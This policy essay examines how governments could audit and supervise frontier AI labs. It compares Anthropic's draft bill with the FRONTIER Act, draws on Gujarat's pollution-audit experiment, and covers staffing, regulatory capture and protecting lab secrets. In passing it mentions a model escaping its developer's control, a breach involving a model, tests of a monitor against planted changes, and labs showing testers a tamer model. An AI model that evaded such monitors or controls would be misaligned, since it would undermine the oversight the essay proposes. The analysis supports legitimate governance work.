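The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that both would require outside evaluation, but the FRONTIER Act is stricter about who may do it. Anthropic's draft sets no standards or licences for evaluators and would let them certify themselves.

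Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the terms of Anthropic's draft. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. A lab could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluator would have 72 hours to tell Commerce about an imminent risk.

The government could then block a model's release or use only if Commerce persuaded a federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. Commerce would also have to show the court that the danger involved either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and that it came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend the model.

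The court would owe no deference to Commerce or to the evaluators. Hashim adds that the court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

The Hugging Face breach shows how slow this process could be. Suppose an auditor had learned of OpenAI's second alert on 5 July, judged the risk imminent and taken the full 72 hours to report it. Commerce would have heard on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed and three days before the break-in began. It would then have had to convince a judge that the tests threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion. The tests probably did not, so the government would have had to let them continue.

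Critics also expect auditors hired by the labs to be too lenient. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) predicts that without licensing, auditors will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Banning fees that depend on the result would not prevent this, because a lab could pay the same fee whatever the auditor found and hire a different one the following year.

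Another complaint is that the rules could not adapt. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass another law to correct a mistake. Both bills would also override state laws on frontier AI, including the audit requirement in Illinois. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today.

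Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Cimino also suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other problems. Hashim, though highly critical, says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, failures to contain a model and the risks of automating AI research.

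Anthropic has some reason to want a judge involved, after the government made it switch off Fable 5 in June. But the 72-hour limit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes for emergency orders would give a lab most of the same protection from arbitrary orders, while letting officials act without waiting for a judge when something could cause harm within days.

Neither bill seems close to passing. In September, according to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that new technology had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". The accord could therefore be the only federal arrangement for AI auditors for some time.

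### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

Since the 1990s, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to have yearly environmental audits. A factory hired an auditor from a list of firms the state regulator had certified, and paid it directly. The auditor measured the factory's air and water pollution and sent the readings to the regulator, which could order a factory to close. The going price of an audit was often too low to cover proper measurements.

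Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. For two years, 240 of them continued to choose and pay their auditors. The other 233 followed new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
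- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to pay for proper measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

The engineers also took readings at factories audited under the old system. The auditors had reported that 7% of those factories were over the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% were. Many auditors had reported figures just under the limit.

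Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within a limit. Audit firms that worked under both the old and new rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones. Because the auditors were the same people, better incentives seem to explain the improvement.

The factories' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about enough to move a typical factory from the 50th percentile of pollution to the 42nd. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate readings. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

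### How far the result applies to AI

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's experiment | White House accord | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The factory | Researchers, at random | The company | Apparently the lab |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central pool | The company, presumably | The lab may, if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Who may audit? | Certified firms | Certified firms | Not defined | Anyone who registers and self-certifies |
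| Who rechecks the work? | Nobody routinely | Independent engineers | Not defined | No body with power to set standards |
| Who hears the findings? | The regulator | The regulator | The board committee | Commerce, if a risk is imminent |

The accord and Anthropic's draft both resemble the system that failed in Gujarat, and in some ways they are weaker. Gujarat's auditors at least had to be certified, and their readings went to a regulator. Certified firms still produced the false readings, which suggests that licences alone would not make the FRONTIER Act's evaluators honest.

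AI auditors may be more scrupulous than the factory auditors were. Several are safety nonprofits whose staff care about the result, and a well-known evaluator has more reputation to lose. But an evaluator can feel pressure even if it is not working for money. METR acknowledged that the need to be invited back influenced how it drafted its report on OpenAI.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Financial auditing offers some evidence that checking auditors helps even if their clients still choose and pay them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and banned those auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients.

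Some foreign governments would not let the new board inspect auditors in their countries. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and they reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often.

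A rough calculation shows why it still helps to change who chooses the auditor. Suppose an audit firm makes $2 million a year in profit from a lab and hopes to keep the contract for five more years, for a total of $10 million. If a harsh report makes the firm 40 percentage points more likely to lose the contract, writing one costs it $4 million on average. Now suppose officials recheck one audit in ten and notice a softened report half the time. The firm then has a 5% chance of being caught, so it would still profit on average from softening the report unless getting caught cost it more than $80 million.

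If officials rechecked every audit, the penalty would need to be only $8 million. If they also assigned auditors for fixed terms, a harsh report would not put the contract at risk. Real auditors also have consciences, but the example shows that occasional checks may not be enough when clients are few and valuable. Only six companies have signed the accord, far fewer than the hundreds of factories in Gujarat.

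An auditor's results would be harder to recheck for AI than for factory smoke. An engineer can repeat a particulate reading and compare it with a legal limit, but there is no agreed measurement like this for the risk from a model. Officials could still have a second team repeat a random sample of the auditor's tests on the same version of the model. Labs would have to save the auditor's settings and keep that version available for testing, unlike the main model in the Hugging Face breach.

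Repeating an auditor's tests would not reveal risks the auditor never tested for. A lab could agree on a narrow scope with an honest auditor and receive an accurate report that missed the most serious risk. The dates OpenAI chose for METR's investigation similarly excluded the first signs of trouble in May. Someone other than the lab therefore needs to set the minimum scope as well as choose the auditor.

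### What auditors could do better than officials

Auditors can bring in specialists as needed. A lab might need people who can study a model's internals one month and network experts the next, and a government would struggle to employ all of them permanently. Desai argues that good AI audits need both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and professional auditors, who know how to test a company's internal controls. Two organisations recently combined a standard examination of security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly testing would still be too slow for the Hugging Face breach, but it is more frequent than testing a model once at launch.

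An auditor can also serve several governments at once. Britain and the EU have little power over a training run in California, but they could require an approved audit before a lab sells a model in their markets. A lab might prefer one thorough audit to separate inspections by three governments, and smaller countries could rely on audits they could not afford to conduct themselves.

Companies can hire auditors without waiting for a law, and may tell them more than they would tell officials who could fine them. They would be less open if auditors had to pass everything to the government. As a reasonable compromise, auditors could report serious findings immediately and keep informal conversations confidential unless they revealed a danger.

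Other jobs need public authority. An auditor could establish that Plover's monitor had caught 31 of 40 planted changes, but it could not decide for the public whether that was safe enough or make the lab delay its expansion. An auditor hired by one lab also has no right to see another lab's records, so it could not carry out a horizontal examination of a shared contractor such as Irregular.

### How to combine them

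Another experiment by Duflo and colleagues suggests how to divide the work between officials and auditors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they gave randomly chosen factories in Gujarat extra government inspections, and these factories cut their pollution only slightly. The inspections that officials chose achieved about three times as much as the same number of random ones would have, because officials targeted the worst polluters. But the regulator often lacked good information about how much each factory was polluting. Officials were therefore better at choosing where to inspect than at tracking pollution at every factory, and honest auditors could have supplied much of the missing information.

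Auditors could repeat a lab's safety tests and check whether staff followed the safety framework and whether the incident log is complete. Officials could use these findings to compare labs, choose what to examine more closely and decide when to intervene. Officials would still need direct access to the lab, because they could not judge an auditor's work if everything they knew came from the auditor.

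The law could protect the auditors' independence in several ways:

- Labs would pay into a common fund, and officials would use it to pay auditors a fixed fee.
- Officials would assign each lab a qualified auditor for perhaps three years, without the possibility of renewal. Assigning a new auditor every year would protect independence slightly better, but auditors would keep leaving just as they had learned how the lab worked.
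- Auditors could not sell advice to frontier labs during their term or for a year or two afterwards.
- The lab and the supervisor would receive the auditor's findings at the same time, so the lab could dispute a finding but not quietly remove it.
- A separate team would recheck a random sample of each auditor's work, and officials could remove an auditor who had softened a report.

Random assignment would work less well with so few qualified firms. If only three could test whether a model could help make a biological weapon, picking one at random would provide little protection, especially if one of them had recently worked for the lab. Officials might have to choose the auditor themselves and publish their reasons. Paying well enough to attract new firms would help, although Desai warns that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers. A law that covered only the largest labs would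 mostly avoid that problem.

The six companies could try much of this without a new law. They have already agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could create the common fund and ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to assign auditors paid from it. They could also agree to send the Center each report when the board committee receives it. A company could still leave after a bad audit, but its departure would at least be public if the companies had published the list of members.

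## Could governments find the staff, and keep them independent?

Governments could probably find enough supervisors for half a dozen frontier labs. They would need roughly a hundred people, many with skills the labs also want, and the cost would be modest. The US government has the most direct reach over the leading labs but is the furthest from having such a team. Keeping supervisors independent looks harder, because labs would have reasons to win them over and politicians to direct them.

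### Who could do the work today

The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety and compliance units have 71 people together and that about 40 more posts are expected in 2027. Those posts depend on a budget that the EU has not yet settled, and the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) shows that some are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. Even with them, the office would fall short of the at least 160 staff that the think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare, recommended for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

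The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At the end of September, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, none of which was hiring.

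California's emergency office and New York's new AI office do not appear to have published staffing figures for this work. New York's office can probably grow more easily, because its parent department covers its running costs by charging the banks and insurers it oversees.

In 2014, the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest US bank groups. At that ratio, six labs would need 90 to 120 dedicated supervisors. The table shows how much of that need each body could meet if all its staff dropped their other work.

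| Body | People available | People per lab, for six labs |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, safety unit only | Over 40 | About 7 |
| EU AI Office, safety and compliance units | 71, or about 111 with the new posts | 12, or about 18 |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff | Over 100 | About 17 |
| CAISSI | About 28, the most that $10 million would pay for | About 5 |
| Federal Reserve's 2014 ratio | 90 to 120 | 15 to 20 |

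These government bodies could not really drop their other work. The EU's compliance unit also deals with other parts of the AI Act, the British institute conducts research, and CAISI, the American body, has 17 tasks under the president's AI plan. But judging by staff numbers, Britain and the EU seem to be within reach of a full supervisory team, while the United States would have to build most of one.

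### What a full team would cost

The CAISSI estimate uses a figure from IFP, an American think tank, which puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200. At that rate, 90 to 120 supervisors would cost $31.5–42 million a year.

IFP also adds one support worker for every six supervisors, 10% for extra overheads, and then 10% for contractors and 8% for computing power, which brings the total to about $48–64 million. The computing budget looks too small, because $3–4 million a year would cover only eight to eleven investigations like METR's at OpenAI, at about $400,000 each. Keeping one expert on duty day and night for emergencies would take about five more people.

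This is still cheap by industry standards, but several times what Congress now provides. IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year for its existing tasks alone. The president's budget requested $27 million for 2027, while a House bill would provide $20 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, believes the centre needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would need.

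Fees on the labs could close the gap. US bank and nuclear regulators already raise much of their money this way, and a steady income from fees would protect an AI supervisor from annual budget fights. If six labs split $64 million equally, each would pay about $11 million. That is trivial for Google but more than 2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold in California's law, so fees should rise with size. The law should also set the fee formula, and labs should not be able to choose their supervisor, because a supervisor might then go easy on a lab to keep its fees.

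### Competing with the labs for people

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that technical staff at top labs can easily earn more than $1 million a year. When it was published in 2025, the AI Office was advertising salaries of $55,000–120,000. The British institute's job adverts that year offered up to about £145,000, roughly half as a special allowance for technical skills. CAISI can pay about as much as the British institute, but NIST advertised one of its technical jobs under a hiring rule for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates".

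Nationality rules and slow hiring can make recruitment difficult, as can low pay. The British institute had about 250 staff by August 2025 despite paying far less than the labs. It hires people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, whereas the AI Office accepts only EU citizens and CAISI only Americans. It was also exempt from much of the usual civil service procedure when it started. The AI Office took several months to hire people, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. At least two of its staff left for the British institute.

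Higher pay would still help, and governments could afford it. Giving each of 120 supervisors another $200,000 a year would cost $24 million. Although the extra pay would not match the best offers from labs, it might persuade people who already want to do public work but need a higher salary. IFP points out that NIST, CAISSI's parent agency, can already pay senior scientists more than the normal federal limit.

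Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggested at the July hearing that experts could come to CAISSI for "tours of duty". Such short stays suit testing better than supervision, because a supervisor needs time to learn how a lab works. If that takes a year and everyone stays for two, half of an 18-person team is still learning at any time. If everyone stays for five years, about 14 of the 18 know the lab well. A team with two-year stays would need about 29 people to have that many experienced supervisors, so paying higher salaries to keep staff longer could save money overall.

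Current contracts make long stays uncertain. The AI Office's new posts start with a one-year contract and can last six years in total. CAISSI's appointment could last up to four years beyond its initial term.

Governments could fill gaps more quickly by borrowing staff. IFP mentions temporary assignments from universities and other agencies but regards them as a stopgap. Experts on loan from a frontier lab would bring useful knowledge but would expect to return there. They should therefore train supervisors or design tests, and should not judge their employer or its rivals.

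Countries could also share specialists. Britain and the EU, for example, could have a joint team examine the same model for both of them to see whether it might help someone make a biological weapon, provided their laws allowed the team to share its findings. Neither would then need a full team of its own, but each would still need enough people to question the joint team's conclusions. Security clearances would also limit who could join.

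### Could AI read the records?

AI could greatly reduce the reading supervisors have to do. Suppose labs send them 10,000 incident and test records a week, ten of which show a serious problem. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take about 1,670 hours, or 42 full-time staff. An AI tool that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would leave about 510 records, which two people could read in a week.

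Supervisors who read a random 200 of the unflagged records would have only about a 2% chance of finding the tenth record, which the tool missed. If the tool missed it because of a systematic blind spot, it would probably miss similar records every week. Supervisors could detect such blind spots more efficiently by planting known problems among the records and checking whether the tool flagged them.

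Using a lab's own model to inspect that lab is also risky, because the model might share the faults it is meant to find, or slip into the perspective of the agents it is studying, as happened during METR's work at OpenAI. Supervisors could use models from two developers and look closely where the results differ. They could also run an open-weight model themselves, which would be weaker, but no lab could change it without their knowledge.

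### How supervisors come to favour the firms they watch

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. This can happen when people move between jobs in government and industry. A supervisor who hopes for a million-dollar job at a lab has a reason not to annoy it, even if nobody mentions the job.

Evidence is mixed on whether regulators favor firms that might later hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found in a 2014 study that more US bank regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, which does not fit a simple trade of leniency for jobs. Banks may instead want people who understand demanding rules, which would reward supervisors for expertise and perhaps for making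 the rules complicated. Like patent examiners, AI supervisors would have a lot of discretion over individual cases, and the pay gap between government and the labs would make the temptation to favor future employers unusually strong.

Supervisors who spend every day with a company's staff can also lose their independence by coming to see its problems as the company does. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a Columbia professor, to review its supervision, and he found its staff too deferential to banks. One person told Beim they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

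Many AI supervisors would already share the labs' outlook when they were hired. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes the British institute as a model for other countries and notes that former OpenAI and Google employees work there. Their knowledge is a large part of why the institute is good, but their background could also lead them to make the same assumptions as lab staff about which risks are serious.

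CAISSI has a more basic conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government, and its mission also includes guarding American technology against foreign regulation. The United States once had a single agency both promote and regulate nuclear power, until Congress split it in 1974 and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Keeping AI supervision separate from industry advocacy from the start would be wise.

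### Do the usual remedies work?

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accepts that supervisors sometimes have real power with little accountability, and lists measures that other industries use against regulatory capture.

Rotation moves supervisors to a different company at least every five years. It weakens personal ties but also loses knowledge, so the supervisory agency should replace perhaps a fifth of each team every year. Rotation also complicates cooling-off periods, which make departing supervisors wait before joining a company they oversaw. The senior examiner of a large US bank must wait one year, and Wills suggests several. Someone who had rotated through three of the six labs would be unable to work for half the industry during the wait, which could put good candidates off. A two-year wait, with the government paying part of their salary, would be fairer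 than a longer unpaid one.

Supervisors who worked outside the company's offices would have less social contact with its staff, but they would also hear less from researchers, who may know about problems that are never logged. Supervisors could spend a few days a month at the lab and write their conclusions elsewhere.

Horizontal examinations, which compare labs with one another, seem the most useful of Wills's remedies, because the specialists conducting them have no long relationship with any one lab. A supervisory team that has grown used to weak monitoring at the lab it oversees would have to explain why other labs do better.

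Wills also suggests giving several agencies overlapping responsibility, and there is some evidence for this. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in 2014 that when federal and state supervisors took turns examining the same US banks, federal supervisors downgraded them about twice as often. A second supervisor can therefore expose a lenient one, though each may also wait for the other to act. Silicon Valley Bank had both a state and a federal supervisor, and neither acted in time. Peer review by another country's supervisor would cost less and leave no doubt about who was responsible.

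The remaining ideas are to hire people with varied backgrounds and to make someone argue against the team's conclusion. Former accident investigators and accountants might ask questions that a former lab researcher would think too obvious. But a permanent devil's advocate may be easy to ignore.

*Large Bank Supervision*, a 2019 report by the Government Accountability Office, reviewed the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which keeps examiners at the largest national banks. It concluded that the agency had policies that reduced the risk of capture but needed to apply them better, including by keeping fuller records of how examiners reached their decisions. These records matter because capture often takes the form of a finding that becomes milder between drafts. If an AI supervisor kept every draft and recorded who changed it and why, a reviewer could see whether a recommended delay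 had been weakened to a suggestion.

### When the pressure comes from politicians

Politicians could use a supervisor to punish a lab they dislike or protect one they favour. CAISI already looks exposed to political pressure. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that the replacement, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

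In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to ABC News, two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI had also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

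Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. They have a point, because closeness alone does not make a testing body useless. The chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute also advises the Prime Minister on AI, and the institute advertises its "direct lines to No. 10" in a job notice, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. The institute still publishes awkward results, including the failures of its own tests, whereas outsiders can no longer check CAISSI in that way.

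CAISSI's staff also have limited protection. The NIST vacancy allows for a one-year trial period. The job then ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". An examiner in that position might hesitate to contradict the White House.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government can use security powers against a lab. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

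The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

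The rulings concern different statutes, so both could survive. Together they suggest that a lab cannot count on the courts to protect it when the government gives a security reason, even if another judge has found that a closely related decision was retaliatory. The dispute was about the terms of a government purchase, not supervision. But a supervisor would have far more damaging information about a lab than a customer does, so the law should forbid officials from using that information in contract disputes.

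### Matching safeguards to worries

Some safeguards protect the public from lenient supervisors, while others protect labs from abusive ones.

| Safeguard | If supervisors are too lenient | If politicians misuse them |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for major decisions | Reviewers can see why a finding became milder | Courts can compare how officials treated different labs |
| A fast appeal | Little help, since labs appeal only against harsh decisions | A lab can challenge an order based on a grudge |
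| Fixed terms for leaders | Some help, if they cannot join a lab soon afterwards | Leaders can refuse improper instructions and keep their jobs |
| Rotation and cooling-off periods | Weaker ties to any one lab | Little help |
| Peer review from abroad | Fresh eyes on a comfortable relationship | Some help, because the reviewers answer to another government |

Appeals could make supervisors more lenient. If a court reviews every delay but nobody reviews approvals, officials who want to avoid being overruled will learn to approve launches. Supervisors who disagree with an approval should therefore be able to take their case to an inspector general, and the agency could publish how often its leaders overrule staff to approve a launch and how often they do so to delay one.

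Fixed terms may be hard to secure in the United States. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, although Congress had given the director a five-year term and limited the grounds for removal. Congress could instead require the supervisor to record any White House instruction about a particular lab and send it to the relevant committees within a few days, so that the president could still give such instructions but not keep them secret.

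## Can labs' secrets be kept safe, and would staff still write candidly?

Governments could keep a lab's most dangerous secrets safe mainly by not copying them. Supervisors can answer most of their questions by reading documents at the lab and testing models on the lab's own computers. Candour is harder to protect, because a frank email that helps a supervisor can also help someone suing the lab. Aviation regulators have kept people reporting by promising not to punish them, but US labs have no such firm promise yet.

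### Regulators have lost companies' secrets before

Wills warns that access to company information may make supervisors a target for hackers. The closest precedent is a breach at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the largest US national banks. On 11 February 2025, Microsoft warned the OCC that an account with administrative privileges was behaving oddly in the OCC's email system, and the OCC disabled the account the next day. By then, hackers had been spying on more than 100 email accounts for over a year, according to *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025).

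The OCC (2025) told Congress in April that the emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' finances that examiners had used in their work. Its acting head blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". Banks also send the OCC assessments of weaknesses in their computer networks. A week after telling Congress, the OCC still had not told banks whether the hackers had obtained any of these assessments.

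JPMorgan Chase and BNY responded by pausing electronic sharing with the OCC, their supervisor. Citigroup, which was under a formal order to fix its problems, continued sharing electronically. The OCC's examiners inside the banks kept their access throughout, so reading on the premises also worked as a fallback.

Good encryption can limit the damage from a breach. In January 2024 an intruder reached a system at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that held chemical plants' security plans. CISA (2024) found no evidence that anyone had taken data, and explained that it had encrypted the files and that the intruder's type of access did not expose the keys. But some of the files at risk may have dated back to 2007. A government supervisor of AI labs could delete its copies much sooner if the law required labs to keep the originals.

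Leaked files may also be doctored. Hackers who broke into the European Medicines Agency in 2020 obtained documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine. BioNTech's *Statement Regarding Cyber Attack on European Medicines Agency* (2020) said that neither company's systems had been breached. The hackers then posted some of the agency's emails online after altering them in ways that the agency said could undermine trust in vaccines. Someone could similarly edit a stolen safety case to make a model look more or less dangerous than it was.

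The European Commission, which already receives labs' model reports, was hacked on 24 March 2026. A spokesman said the attack affected part of the Commission's cloud infrastructure but not its internal systems (Insurance Journal, *European Commission's Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account*, 2026).

Each extra copy of a lab's file gives thieves another place to try, although labs have security failures too and a well-run government system could be safer than a lab's. Suppose every organisation that holds a file has a 2% chance of having it stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The risk of theft is then 2% if only the lab has the file, and about 8% if three governments also keep copies.

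### The least exposing way to answer each question

| What supervisors want to see | Harm if it leaked | Access that should be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries like those in a system card | Small, mostly embarrassment | The lab sends a copy |
| Incident logs | Moderate, since they may contain customers' data and unrepaired flaws | The lab sends a short entry for each event, and supervisors read the full logs on its systems |
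| Safety cases with dangerous-capability results | Serious, since test methods could help someone planning an attack | The lab sends the argument and the scores, and a few specialists read the methods at the lab |
| Security plans | Serious, since they would guide a thief | Supervisors read them at the lab, or have experts try to break in and receive only the result |
| Model weights | Severe and irreversible | Supervisors run tests on the lab's computers and keep no copy |

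A lab's secrets are safest when supervisors receive only test results, but results alone are also the hardest evidence to check. In the Plover example, a supervisor told only that the monitor had caught 38 of 40 planted changes could not tell whether the changes were easy to spot. Supervisors could accept results alone for most tests and fully examine a few, chosen at random, at the lab.

When officials read files at the lab, the lab can learn what they suspect by seeing which files they open. To prevent this, the supervisor could control the reading room's terminals and keep the access records. Officials would also need to take notes, which the supervisor would have to protect.

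Kolt and colleagues put information security first among the qualities a government body needs to receive labs' information, and suggest that specialist agencies each receive the material in their own field. A biosecurity agency, for example, would hold the biology results and a cybersecurity agency the hacking results. Someone who broke into one agency would then get only part of a lab's information. But each agency would also see only part of it, so somebody would still need to assess how the lab's risks combine.

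### Why supervisors rarely need the weights

Weights are easy to carry away. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could strip out its safeguards, and nobody could recall the copies.

Supervisors mostly want to know what a model does, which they can find out by running it at the lab. Testers can also examine the model's internals there, known as white-box access, by sending in their code, running it beside the model and taking away only the measurements. A government copy of the model would need an expensive, secure computing centre and would soon be out of date because labs keep training.

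The main reason for supervisors to want a copy of a model's weights is that a lab could give testers a tamer version than the one its engineers use. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them, would help. Supervisors could check that the model under test has the same hash as the model in use. They would have to watch the check or run it with their own software, because the lab controls the machines.

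Supervisors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a lab that saw them in advance could train its model on them. Both sides might therefore prefer a sealed computing environment, in which the lab cannot read the tests and the testers cannot remove the weights. After a serious incident, officials could order the lab to preserve the model involved. Such an order would have let investigators test the main model in the Hugging Face breach.

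### When the result itself is dangerous

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks on encryption methods in detail, because neither affected any system in use. The company disclosed much less about its next discoveries. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, each lab had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The labs said this posed no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

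The labs had been talking to the government since the summer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Commerce Department's testing centre about their progress. The administration then asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. But two days later, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA disputed having asked for a pause.

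The official warnings were confusing too. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies including the NSA found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both could be true if the danger is real but not imminent, though the public had no way to check.

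Most officials needed to know only which systems were affected, how much computing power an attack would take and how many people at each lab could see the method, not the mathematics. Someone independent still had to check the reasoning, because a lab could be mistaken and moving the country to new encryption is expensive. A few government cryptographers could have done this at the labs without taking the proofs away.

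The choice of agency is more awkward. VandeHei argues that only the NSA has the skills and staff for an encryption crisis, but the NSA also breaks other countries' codes. Labs and allied governments might suspect it of wanting to exploit an encryption weakness before everyone had fixed it. A supervision law could require officials to log everyone who is told of such a weakness, and forbid its use for spying without a separate, recorded decision.

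### What the law would keep confidential

US law already protects much of what a lab might hand over. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Most of a safety case should qualify for this exemption.

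Banks get broader protection because a separate exemption covers material related to the examination of financial institutions, including the supervisors' own conclusions. Congress would have to write an equivalent for AI labs. Banks can also give their supervisor legally privileged documents without losing that privilege against anyone else. Without a similar rule, a lab's lawyers would have good reason to withhold their own analysis of an incident.

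Bank examination findings belong to the regulator, and a bank generally may not publish findings about itself without permission. This part of bank secrecy is less worth copying for AI labs, because they do not face bank runs. The law could let a lab publish a finding about itself as long as it published the whole finding, apart from details that would help attackers.

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from the state's public-records law, though officials can pass incident reports to other parts of government. The EU's AI Act tells officials to request only the data they strictly need and to delete it once they no longer need it. The Act also lets the Commission share confidential material with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

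Several governments might request copies of the same safety case, which would then be only as secure as the least secure government holding it. Bank supervisors from different countries meet in "supervisory colleges" to discuss the multinational banks they share. AI supervisors could do the same, with one of them hosting a reading room for the others. The United States might still refuse to let foreign officials read results with military uses, in which case those officials might see only the conclusions.

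### What supervisors should publish about themselves

Confidentiality also hides supervisors' mistakes. Robertson and colleagues found that some banks learned the extent of the OCC breach from Bloomberg. The OCC gave public notice of an incident two weeks after Microsoft warned it, but didn't send bank chief executives the details until 62 days after the warning (OCC, 2025). An AI lab that signed the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report a serious breach of its own.

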